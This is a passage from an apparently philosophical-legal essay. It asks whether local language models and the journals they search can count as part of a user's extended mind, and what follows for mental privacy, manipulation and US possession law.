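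Later theorists dropped the idea that an outside part must do what a brain does. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) calls this a second wave, in which outside resources need only complement the brain. Pen and paper help with long multiplication because they hold digits steadily, which brains do badly. Some of these theorists rate how closely a person and a tool fit together instead of setting a threshold. Their scales include reliability, trust, the flow of information between person and tool, and how individualized the tool has become to its user.

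This version suits language models better, since a model trained on a large part of the internet does not resemble anybody's memory. But it makes being part of a person's mind a matter of degree, so a court, or anyone else who needs a yes-or-no answer, must decide what degree is enough.

### Four people and their models

Ines, who has a failing memory and a model linked to decades of journals, is closer to Otto than the three other users considered here. A columnist drafts with a local model every day and argues with it about her pieces, but keeps no notes that it can consult. A cook asks a local model, once, how long to boil an egg. A second columnist has the same habits as the first columnist but uses a hosted chatbot.

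Ines passes the test of constant use, but the cook fails it for the same reason as the guidebook reader. The columnists pass it for their work, though perhaps not for the rest of their lives. Clark and Chalmers allow for partial cases like this when they suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals but no others.

Access is more complicated for Ines than for Otto, who only has to turn pages. Her program has to find the relevant entries among thousands and pass them to the model. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explain it with a system they built from 58 of Clark's publications. They split the text into passages, and software turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts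 it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and passes them to the model along with the question.

Ines can therefore find an entry without remembering how she worded it, but the search can also miss the entry she needs. Clark and Chalmers discuss a woman named Lucy whose brain has a poor connection to its memory. They say Lucy still has beliefs, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve them and got mixed results. So whether Ines's journals hold her beliefs depends partly on how well her search software works.

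Language models differ from notebooks in how automatically people trust them. Otto doesn't argue with his notebook, but Ines and the columnists argue with their models. Still, when Ines's model shows her an entry in which she decided not to sell the house, she accepts it as her decision, much as Otto accepts the address in his notebook. But when it suggests why she might have decided that, she treats the suggestion as an opinion.

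The condition of past endorsement divides Ines's text the same way. She wrote the journals because she believed what she was writing, so they meet it. She did not write the model's weights, and the model's comments did not exist until she asked for them, so neither meets it. The first columnist has nothing that meets the condition, because her model contains no record of what she thinks.

| Condition | Ines | Columnist, local | Cook | Columnist, hosted |
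|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Yes, for work | No | Yes, for work |
| Easy access | Yes, if the search works | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the service and account last |
| Automatic trust | For her entries, not for the model's comments | No | Probably | No |
| Past endorsement | For her entries, not for the model's comments | No | No | Only for saved statements of her own |

On the original conditions, Ines's journals are the best candidate for a part of her mind. The model is also a candidate, because without it the journals would not be accessible enough to meet those conditions. Otto can leaf through one notebook, but Ines, who has a poor memory, cannot leaf through thirty years of diaries whenever she wonders what she thinks about her brother. An ordinary search program would give her some of this access, which weakens the case for counting the model but does not defeat it.

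Smart and colleagues asked whether the *model* counted as an extended system, with the stored text as its notebook, and decided that it did not. One difficulty was that a separate program started each search, whereas Otto reaches for his notebook himself. Ines, like Otto, starts her own searches, so this difficulty does not arise if the extended mind is hers. They also worried that the model might answer from what it had learned about Clark in training instead of from the retrieved passages. No developer has trained a model on Ines's diaries, so an answer about her quarrel either draws on them or is a guess. If her program displays the retrieved passages, as theirs does, she can read them to check which it is.

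The first columnist might say that her laptop does some of her processing, though she can't claim that it holds her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes, and the columnist does much the same with a model that replies. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system becomes part of someone's cognition: the person and the system adapt to each other, the system does the work of a mental function, and the two are causally coupled. The columnist adapts to her model, but its weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it. Ines's model also has fixed weights, but her system as a whole changes with her because the model can later retrieve every correction she writes in the journal.

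### What changes when the model runs at home

The two columnists differ only in where their models run, which makes the first columnist's tool more dependable. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds with online AI become vulnerable if the services become unavailable. A laptop can break too, but its owner can keep a copy of the model on another disk.

The local model is also more stable. Bye and Kuhlmann report that after China adopted rules in 2026 against engineering emotional dependence, major platforms removed their companion functions, and millions of users lost access to their past interactions. The owner of a downloaded model decides when to replace it, what instructions to give it and which notes it can consult.

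Outside editing matters most to someone like Ines. Companies now offer assistants that remember earlier conversations. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) warns that such a memory can be "subtly shaped, nudged, edited, or even maliciously hacked" and recommends memory that users own and control. Clark and Chalmers asked in 1998 whether Otto would believe a false entry someone else had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. With local storage, no company has routine access to the journals, though malware or a relative with the password could still alter them.

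Running a model locally doesn't make its answers more trustworthy or remove biases that the developer trained into the weights. If anything, the columnist who moves from a hosted model to one on her laptop will see more mistakes, because the models that fit on a laptop are weaker.

Running a model locally therefore makes access more secure and protects what the user has endorsed, but it differs from using a hosted model only in degree. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows, and he expects people to get used to this with more personalized AI. A hosted assistant could meet that standard as long as its owner did not interfere with it.

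### Whether people check what a model tells them

If people absorb a model's output without scrutiny, they treat it as Otto treats his notebook. To test whether people do this, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments were preregistered, which means the researchers committed to their plans in advance. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

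Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. They used it on more than half of the trials, according to Brian's Newsletter's *The AI Mind Trick*. Their accuracy rose about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* that participants accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* puts acceptance of wrong answers at 80%.

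Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the assistant still made them do worse. Shaw and Nave found more of this "cognitive surrender" among participants who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

These were short puzzles with one right answer, so the results do not show how people treat a model they have used for months with their own notes. Long experience might make Ines more careful, because she would know what mistakes her model tends to make. But the participants had everything they needed to solve the puzzles, while Ines often can't remember the events the model is describing and can check its account only by reading the entry.

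In the experiments, participants who accepted wrong answers without question met the condition of automatic trust, while those who checked the answers did not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls automatic endorsement the main way human-AI teams fail, and infers that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". If automatic trust is strictly required, a model counts as part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's, so any resulting legal protection would go to the most credulous users.

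A defender can answer that people also question their own memories. Inga might wonder whether the museum is on 53rd Street and check a map, but nobody would conclude that her memory is outside her mind. On this reading, the condition requires only that someone accept a source by default, even if they check it when something seems off. Ines's attitude to her journal entries meets the condition, but the columnist's attitude to her model still doesn't, because she keeps the model to have something to argue with.

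### Accounts that allow for a critical user

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of criticism that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. *Doom Researching* distinguishes between researchers who have AI find a reference, those who have it summarize papers instead of reading them, and those who let it decide which questions matter and what to conclude. Clark's proposal makes scrutiny part of using an extended mind well, which is in tension with the condition he and Chalmers set out in 1998 that a person automatically endorse the information an outside resource provides.

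Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), avoid the problem by starting from AI tools that contribute to what their users can do without acting autonomously. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers this approach because it does not require automatic endorsement. *AI Extenders* also lists dangers that a notebook hardly poses, such as manipulation through the tool and the loss of skills that the user hands over to it.

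In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo (2025) imagines a future in which AI has every human skill and people work mostly in combination with machines. Schools and employers, he argues, should then judge individuals by what they add to their human-machine teams. His argument draws on the extended mind thesis, but the word "team" suggests that people and machines work together without being parts of one another's minds.

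Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou go further in *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026), arguing that designers should treat AI as a component of its user's cognition. In their model, people keep responsibility for goals, values and judgment, the AI contributes pattern-finding and rapid synthesis, and each constrains the other. They fear "unstructured delegation", in which people also hand over evaluation, and propose measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Ines, who corrects her model and records the result, does roughly what they recommend. However, their main argument is that this design would make AI safer, which could be true even if nothing outside the skull is part of a person's mind.

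Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, reaches a similar view from the 4E tradition, which holds that thinking is embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through activity and extended into tools. Noller argues that language models help to constitute human agency rather than merely influence it from outside. The account also covers recommender systems, which select the posts or products people see. A theory this broad is a poor guide to premise 3 because it does little to distinguish Ines's case from the cook's.

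### Connected to a mind or part of one

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of one. They argue that a pencil doesn't think that two and two make four just because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they stand for.

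Clark replied that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does, and the question is whether a person and a tool together form such a system. Other defenders answer the point about meaning by saying that a thinking system may include some parts whose meaning is borrowed. These replies show that an outside object could be part of a mind. To show that a particular object is part of one, a defender still needs the conditions or something like them.

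In 2004, Robert Rupert offered a more modest alternative called embedded cognition, in which the mind stays inside the body but relies heavily on things outside it. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) explains the difference as one between causing and constituting. For Rupert, the notebook affects Otto's thinking, while for Clark and Chalmers it is part of his thinking. Rupert also pointed out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack, such as better recall for words people came up with themselves. The second wave can accept this, since it no longer requires outside parts to resemble a brain, but it then loses the support of the parity principle.

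Behavioural experiments are unlikely to settle whether a model is part of a person's mind. Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3", a third kind of thinking beside intuition and deliberation, but their participants would have given the same answers if they had deferred to an adviser. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* argues that doubters must either deny that a mental state is defined by what it does or name something that a fully integrated system still lacks. Rupert's supporters can reply that they don't have to name anything if their simpler theory explains the same behaviour.

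Clark and Chalmers's own appeal to simplicity helps to sort the cases. It is simpler to say that Ines refuses to sell the house because she has decided not to than to say that she refuses because she believes her laptop contains a record of that decision. The extended view therefore has a real advantage in her case. It adds nothing to the explanation of the columnist's case, where we can say that she asked a model for objections, found one convincing and changed her mind. People describe conversations in the same way, so the embedded view seems better for her.

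### Whether the mind would include the whole internet

If a notebook can be part of a mind, critics ask why Wikipedia isn't part of everyone's. Clark and Chalmers answer that the internet usually fails several of their conditions at once, although some files on a person's own computer might meet them. This reply was stronger in 1998, when few people had internet access on their phones. Someone who now looks everything up on a phone and believes the first result comes close to meeting the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic trust. The main reason to exclude the internet is the condition that the person has endorsed the information in the past, which is the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure about.

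The same worry applies to a downloaded model, because it holds a large amount of public knowledge in a file that millions of people may have. Clowes and colleagues accept that one resource, such as a public database drawn from Wikipedia, could be part of many minds. A defender of premise 3 could say the same of a popular model's weights, but doesn't have to. If past endorsement is necessary, Ines's mind includes the journal entries that the model finds for her but not the information in its weights about the kings of Denmark.

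### A notebook or an adviser

Language models in particular face the objection that they produce things their users never thought. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, but a model's answer also reflects the writing of many strangers and the choices of the company that trained it. This makes the model seem more like an adviser than a notebook, and people do not normally think of their advisers as parts of themselves.

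Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo develop this point most fully. They argue that older theories assume only the human generates anything, which implies that a tool that responds smoothly to its user must be carrying out the user's intentions. They describe a smart tennis racket that anticipates and alters the player's strokes, even though the player may feel in complete control. They also compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by predicting what the potter wants. They conclude that working with such a system is closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook, though it isn't quite the same as either.

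Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can be part of another's mind. They cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered names for him at crowded tournaments. So resembling a person does not disqualify a model. But Nell supplied the names of people her husband had already met, much as Ines's model finds what Ines once wrote. The example gives less support for counting a model as part of a columnist's mind when it supplies an argument she has never considered.

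In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe a common distinction between tools that improve someone's abilities and tools that do the work instead. On this view, a calculator spares people the arithmetic without making them better at it. They put AI advisers in the second group and warn that a company could program one to nudge users towards choices that suit the company. Noller reports a related worry from Haraldsen, that digital tools often serve corporate interests that conflict with those of their users. The developer of a local model cannot adjust the steering after the user downloads it, but any steering already trained into the weights remains.

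Authorship may matter more than where an idea came from. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a speaker who can't find the word to describe a philosopher's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it and continues. The colleague supplied the word, but the opinion was already the speaker's, and the sentence is now the speaker's too. Clowes and colleagues similarly credit an architect, not the maker of her design software, with the buildings she designs, because she controls how the software contributes.

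Ines does something like this when she argues with her model and writes the outcome in her journal. The model's suggestion is advice until she has corrected, accepted and recorded it. It then meets the same conditions as Otto's address, so on Clark and Chalmers's view it is one of her beliefs, regardless of where it came from. The same reasoning applies to the poisoner's plans.

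## From part of the mind to protected by right

Even if Ines's journals and the model that searches them are part of her mind, it takes a further step to conclude, as in Premise 4, that a state interferes with her right to think freely if it watches or bans her use of them. We can know what a mind is made of without knowing how we should treat its parts. Philosophers usually supply this step with a principle of ethical parity: we should judge damaging or reading a part of the mind outside the brain as we would judge damaging or reading the brain itself.

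### Parity can raise protection or lower it

The philosopher Neil Levy gave the principle its strong form. He holds that, other things being equal, altering an outside aid to thinking is ethically on a par with altering the brain, according to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Levy used this idea differently. Most people see nothing wrong with buying a better smartphone to help them remember things. If the phone is part of the mind, he argued, they should have no objection in principle to a pill that does the same job. He tried to extend people's relaxed attitude about gadgets to brains, whereas the extension argument tries to extend the protection of brains to laptops. Parity alone doesn't justify either direction, since a state could also satisfy it by treating brains as casually as it now treats notebooks.

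Two critics, DeMarco and Ford, point to differences between the brain's memory and an outside record. Memories change when people recall them, and they affect what people notice and want, while stored text stays the same. Memories also shape conscious experience more directly. And people can replace a phone but not a hippocampus, which the brain needs to form long-term memories. Ines keeps correcting her journals, so they are less static than most records, but she could still restore them from a spare disk in an afternoon.

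DeMarco and Ford therefore keep only a weaker principle, that parity holds to the extent that the reasons for objecting to a change inside the head also apply to the change outside it. This is hard to reject, but it means the idea of the extended mind adds little to the argument, because someone still has to examine the reasons one by one.

### Whether breaking a laptop can be assault

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos apply the parity principle to damage. They argue that deliberately compromising a device integrated with a person's thinking is plausibly an assault and not just damage to property. Their first premise is that intentional harm to a part of a person responsible for mental or other faculties is personal assault. They take this from a British precedent, which covered injury to any part of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". Their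 second premise is that outside objects can be such parts if they are properly integrated with the person's thinking.

Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malware ruins two laptops, one new and one whose owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On their view, the hacker has assaulted only the second owner. Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born seeing in monochrome, has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sound. In 2012, police who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos say that if the police had broken the device and scrambled his perception of colour, calling this property damage would be a prejudice in favour of flesh.

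Carter and Palermos argue that destroying a device can be an assault even if the device is replaceable. Bionic limbs may one day be just as replaceable, they say, and cutting one off would still be an assault. They concede that current hardware is easy to replace if its owner has a backup, and conclude that attacks on online accounts and cloud backups are the more serious worry. Ines, a local user, keeps her journals off the cloud for privacy, so unless she makes her own copies, destroying her laptop would harm her more than it would harm someone who stored their journals with Google.

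Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, replies that the idea is either a change of terminology or a mistake. If "assault" simply becomes the word for damage to an extended mind, nothing follows about how wrong the damage is. If the word is supposed to bring stronger protection, the idea falsely assumes that the right against assault always protects people more than the right against property damage does. This seems correct about Ines, because a court that heard what the laptop did for her could punish a vandal severely without deciding whether it was part of her mind.

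Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended mind cannot reliably ground legal protections, and the disagreement between rival tests for extension supports this. Carter and Palermos require continuous two-way interaction between person and device. A stored phone number fails that test, but the columnist who argues with her model all day has a good claim that the model is part of her mind, although her claim was weak under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Whether hacking the model counted as assaulting her would therefore depend on which test the court used.

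Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only damage, so it could apply to police who wipe a disk or keep a laptop for a year, but not to police who copy the disk and return the machine. Carter and Palermos claim only that extended assault deserves serious consideration.

### Mental data

To cover the reading of data, the extension argument depends on Palermos's later work. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, quotes his definition of "mental data" as dynamic, informationally integrated data stored in applications of "cognitively integrated technologies". Ines's corrected and searchable journals would meet this definition.

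In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos explains that people have so far had nearly absolute mental privacy without needing a law, because others could hardly read the detailed contents of their brains. People lose this privacy as they move their memories into devices. He suggests that the law might forbid access to mental data in all circumstances, or that companies might build products that nobody can open, even if the law demands it. He concedes that public safety might require access in extreme cases, such as to prevent a terrorist attack.

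Capriati doubts the comparison with brains, because few people think that going through their phone is as grave as reading their mind. He suggests that we value our thoughts partly because they never fit perfectly into language, whereas the contents of a phone are already in words or pictures. People's intuitions vary more than he assumes. In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) mentions a patient with a brain stimulator who dismissed worries about its privacy and was more concerned about their smartphone. Still, Capriati identifies a real difference. Ines chose what to type, and the police can't learn what she left out by searching her disk.

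Protecting an extended mind is also difficult in practice. Clowes and colleagues examine a rule they call "For My Eyes Only", under which only the person whose mind is extended may look at the extension. To obey it, an outsider has to know which files are part of someone's mind, and can find out only by studying how the person uses them. A detective, for example, would have to read Ines's journals to find out whether the rule protects them. The state could avoid this problem by protecting every personal device, but it would then protect many files that are not part of anyone's mind, and would need another reason for doing so.

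White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, think that lawmakers can use the concept before philosophers agree on it. They compare it to sentience, which has no settled theory. A British animal welfare law still covers octopuses and crabs because a scientific review found good enough evidence that they are sentient. But White and Skorburg propose classifying some apps as high-impact, such as a dieting app that could worsen an eating disorder. A mistake about the app would mean some unnecessary paperwork for its maker, whereas a court that wrongly decided a log was part of a suspect's mind would, if the protection were absolute, prevent the police from ever reading it.

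### Diaries, letters and bodies

Courts have long accepted diaries and letters as evidence, even though a diary can be part of its writer's thinking. A defender of absolute protection for chat logs can answer that the law has been wrong about diaries, or that a chat log reveals much more than a diary does. The second answer is a good reason to make the police meet a high standard before they read the log, but it does not explain why they should never be allowed to read it.

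*Riley v. California*, a 2014 ruling that Carter and Palermos welcome, illustrates this. The US Supreme Court remarked that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for part of human anatomy. It then ruled that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but they can still search one if they get a warrant.

The anatomical comparison does less to support the extension argument than it seems to, because the state may search and restrain bodies. Police fingerprint people they arrest and, with the right authority, take blood from drivers they suspect of drinking. Prisons confine the entire person. If Ines's laptop were literally part of her, it would deserve the considerable but limited protection that the law gives to bodies. Giving it the absolute protection of unspoken thought would require a further argument.

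Vagle, in *"Neural Lace," Extended Cognition, and Privacy*, asks whether anything should be off limits even to a warrant once devices hold enough to reconstruct people's inner thoughts. *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos' "Data, Metadata, Mental Data?"* (2023), a commentary published alongside White and Skorburg's, answers no. It objects that Palermos would place data "beyond the power of a warrant" even though possessing some data, such as images of child abuse, is a crime. It also claims, while admitting that this is contentious, that if governments could read minds, many people would accept their doing so, with legal authority, to find evidence of such crimes. This applies parity in the other direction, giving the brain the diary's weaker protection. Anyone alarmed by that has a reason to keep the two categories apart, as Capriati recommends.

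A broad parity rule would also protect criminals' notes, and would give the most protection to the criminals who relied on them most. Investigators could not read the records of a fraudster who worked out his false accounts with a model every day, though they could at least question one who kept the accounts in his head. The poisoner would have every incentive to discuss his whole plan with the model on his laptop. If the rule made an exception for plans to harm others, somebody would have to decide, before opening the log, whether it probably contained such a plan. Judges already make that kind of decision from outside evidence when they issue warrants.

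### Thinking under observation

A rival argument supports some of the same protections without claiming anything about where the mind ends. To think well, people have to try out ideas that are embarrassing, mistaken, or likely to look bad to a stranger, and they avoid those ideas if they believe someone is watching. Private records of thinking therefore deserve strong protection whether they are part of the mind or only aid it. The American legal scholar Neil Richards defends a version of this argument under the name "intellectual privacy".

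The argument depends on claims about behaviour that researchers have tested. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied how Wikipedia use changed after newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. He tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had risen to about 3.0 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter, and had not recovered when the study ended.

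Reading an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs is legal, and most readers presumably had innocent reasons, so the drop suggests that surveillance deterred people who had nothing to hide. However, Penney could not assign people at random to be watched, and interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, reduced this problem by comparing searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. After June 2013, searches fell for the terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

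These two studies concern what people look up. Older research comes closer to measuring how well they think. *Social Facilitation*, by Charles Bond and Linda Titus (1983), combined the results of 241 experiments on nearly 24,000 participants. When other people were present, participants did complex tasks more slowly and less accurately. The presence of others explained only 0.3% to 3% of the variation in a typical experiment. Scanning software also may not affect people the way a person in the room does.

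There is good evidence that known surveillance narrows what people are willing to look up, and weaker evidence that it makes their reasoning worse. None of this evidence concerns language models. The deterrent is probably at least as strong for them, but this is an inference from the fact that a conversation reveals more than the title of an article.

The argument has a limit that the parity argument lacks. Cassinadri points out that someone who doesn't know about a breach of her mental privacy won't censor herself. A single search that Ines never discovers would not change how she thinks, though it might still wrong her. This does little to excuse large secret government programmes, since they tend to become public, as the American one did, and people then have to wonder about the next one. But if the police need a warrant, based on evidence against a particular person, before they read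 anything, most people have little reason to change what they type.

### What each argument protects

Here "strict parity" means that an integrated device gets the same protection as a brain, without exceptions.

| What the state does | Strict parity | Chilling effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scans everyone's devices | Wrong | Very hard to justify, because it deters everyone |
| Searches one suspect's device under a warrant | Wrong, whatever the evidence | Acceptable, because it deters few innocent people |
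| Takes away a model that someone relies on | Wrong, as an injury to the person | No direct objection |
| Restricts the release of new weights | No objection, as nobody's mind includes them yet | No objection, as nobody is watching |

Strict parity treats Ines and the poisoner identically in every row. Under the argument from chilling effects, both also get the same protection from scanning, but for the sake of Ines and millions like her. The poisoner benefits because nobody can exempt her from scanning without exempting him too. Once a pharmacist reports that the poisoner has bought something alarming, that reason no longer applies to him, and a judge can let the police read his log.

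The argument from chilling effects also covers more people. The cook with an embarrassing medical question has no extended mind to protect, but she may well not ask it if she thinks the police will see it. The argument doesn't cover the loss of the tool, however. If officers took Ines's laptop without reading anything on it, nobody would have watched her, but she would still have lost her memory aid. The parity argument describes that harm better, though so does the simpler observation that she depends on the laptop as other people depend on a wheelchair.

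### Manipulation through the tool

If part of a mind lies outside the skull, other people can change it without touching the body. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Carter proposes that this violates freedom of thought whenever someone bypasses a person's own faculties and either causes her to acquire a belief or desire she cannot easily give up, or deletes or blocks one of her attitudes.

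Carter gives Otto a memory implant with online storage and describes four ways to wrong him. One update adds public holidays to his calendar without telling him. Another, which he has to accept or refuse in a hurry, keeps inserting an algorithm's suggestions until he can't tell them from his own plans. A third update deletes entries that the software classifies as clutter. A new product connects his stored ideas for him and, as a side effect, blocks insights he would have had himself.

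A company that hosted Ines's journals could do the first three to her overnight, but it couldn't do them on her own laptop unless she installed its software. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) examines what it means to pay rent for part of one's mind, and cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's hope that capable AI agents will one day run locally and fully under their users' control.

However, local control doesn't address Carter's fourth case or any slant trained into the weights. Suppose Ines's model has a slight tendency to advise people to forgive their relatives. Ines can argue with any one suggestion, so the model doesn't bypass her faculties as a forged journal entry would. But she may never notice the tendency, and over several years it could influence many of the conclusions she writes down. When the model later retrieves those conclusions, she will trust them as her own.

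Freezing a model also preserves its faults, so the errors in Ines's model will stay until she replaces it. Clowes and colleagues imagine an app that supplies its user with facts about women's basketball. When the maker corrects an error in the app, the user's extended beliefs change without her consent, but she would have had more reason to complain if the maker had left the error alone.

Cassinadri considers what to do when the device itself is the source of the manipulation. He proposes two layers of protection, first for the biological person and then for the device. He compares two epilepsy patients with the same kind of implant, which warned them of seizures. Rita Leggett came to regard hers as part of herself and suffered badly when she had to give it up, while the other patient felt constantly sick and out of control. Only Leggett's device deserved protection, because the other patient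 needed protection from the implant.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the extended mind thesis to argue against state interference with local models. If a model can be part of Ines's mind, then a developer who hid a slant in its weights has tampered with her mind, and the state has a reason to inspect models before people download them. It could do so without reading anyone's prompts, but it would still be regulating the tools people think with, on the grounds that this protects their freedom of thought.

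### The version of premise 4 that survives

Premise 4 fails if it means that watching or removing an integrated model is the same wrong as reading or injuring a brain. But one can defend the weaker premise that a state interferes with people's freedom to think when it watches their private work with a model, or when it damages or takes away a model their thinking depends on. The interference is more serious the more people the state watches, the more this deters them, and the harder the loss is to repair.

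People who think that the mind stops at the skull can accept this premise. It gives Ines a strong claim against scanning and, if the police ever take her laptop, a strong claim to get a working copy back quickly. It gives the poisoner the same claim against scanning, but none against a judge who has independent evidence. The premise gives neither of them a claim to unreleased weights. Since it makes the interference a matter of degree, the justification that premise 5 requires must also be a matter of degree.

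## Private possession and thought at home in US law

Most American cases about how far the government may interfere with private thought have involved pornography. The US Constitution does not mention freedom of thought. The closest right in American case law is the right to keep obscene material at home, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1969. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), three judges on the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court applied that right to images that a man had allegedly made with an AI model on his own laptop.

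### Three reels of film in a desk drawer

The right to possess obscene material at home comes from the US Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Federal and state agents had a warrant to search a house in Atlanta for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found little, but one agent found three reels of film in a bedroom desk drawer. The agents watched the films for about 50 minutes on the owner's projector, decided they were obscene and arrested him. A jury convicted him of knowingly possessing obscene matter, a Georgia felony punishable by one to five years in prison.

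Georgia argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, did not cover obscenity, and that if a state could protect its citizens' bodies, it could also protect their minds. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied for the Court that the earlier obscenity cases were about selling, mailing and displaying the material. This case involved a right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, and a right to be free from government intrusion at home. The state, he wrote, "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch. He thought Georgia was claiming a power to control the moral content of people's thoughts, and wrote that a state "cannot constitutionally premise legislation on the desirability of controlling a person's private thoughts".

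Georgia also argued that obscene films might lead people to commit sex crimes. Marshall found little evidence for this, and added that a free society normally deters crime through education and punishment. "Given the present state of knowledge", a state could no more ban the films on this ground than it could ban chemistry books because someone might use them to make homemade spirits. The chemistry book is the closest thing in the opinion to a language model. But homemade spirits are far less dangerous than a nerve agent, and Marshall's remark about the state of knowledge implies that better evidence could change the answer.

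In a footnote, the Court said that governments could still ban the possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. It also declined to say whether they could ban other kinds of printed, filmed or recorded material. It gave the example of a law against holding defence information that could be used to injure the United States, and said "compelling reasons may exist" for overriding the right to possess such material.

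Later rulings confined the right to the home. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the government could punish someone for distributing obscene booklets to willing adults. Other decisions let Congress ban importing obscene material, even for private use, and carrying it across state lines. So a person may keep such material at home but has no right to obtain it. If the same reasoning applies to models, *Stanley* might protect someone who already has a copy, but it would not prevent restrictions on releasing weights.

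### Real victims and imagined ones

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to extend the right to sexual images of real children. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in a man's home. As the Seventh Circuit recounts, the justices found the case obviously different from *Stanley* because Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures, not trying to regulate the owner's mind. Punishing possession would shrink the market for such pictures, which were also a permanent record of the abuse. There was also evidence that abusers used them to seduce other children.

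Congress then went further. In 1996 it banned computer-generated images that merely appeared to show a minor, whether or not they were obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the ban, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck it down for images made without real children. The government had offered four justifications:

- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government may not keep material from adults because children might see it.
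- The images would encourage paedophiles to act. The Court said that a tendency to encourage crime was not enough without a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse.
- Banning the images would help to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few pornographers would risk prison by abusing children if fakes sold just as well.
- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that real images were real. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

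The cases differ in how the harm comes about. Making the photographs in *Osborne* required exploiting a child, so the harm began before the owner looked at them. In *Free Speech Coalition*, any harm depended on what a viewer might later do. The poisoner's log resembles the material in *Free Speech Coalition*, because writing it hurts nobody.

Congress tried again in 2003 with a narrower law, which covers only obscene images but applies even if the child shown does not exist. Under the current test, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest, as average people would judge by their community's standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious value. The Supreme Court had never ruled on possessing obscene images at home when they showed no real child.

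| Case | Material | Real child? | Obscene? | Can the state punish keeping it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanley* (1969) | Films | No | Yes | No |
| *Osborne* (1990) | Photographs | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| *Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Computer-generated images | No | Not necessarily | No |
| *Anderegg* (2026) | Images from an AI model | No | Yes, according to the charge | No, in this case |

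### *United States v. Anderegg*

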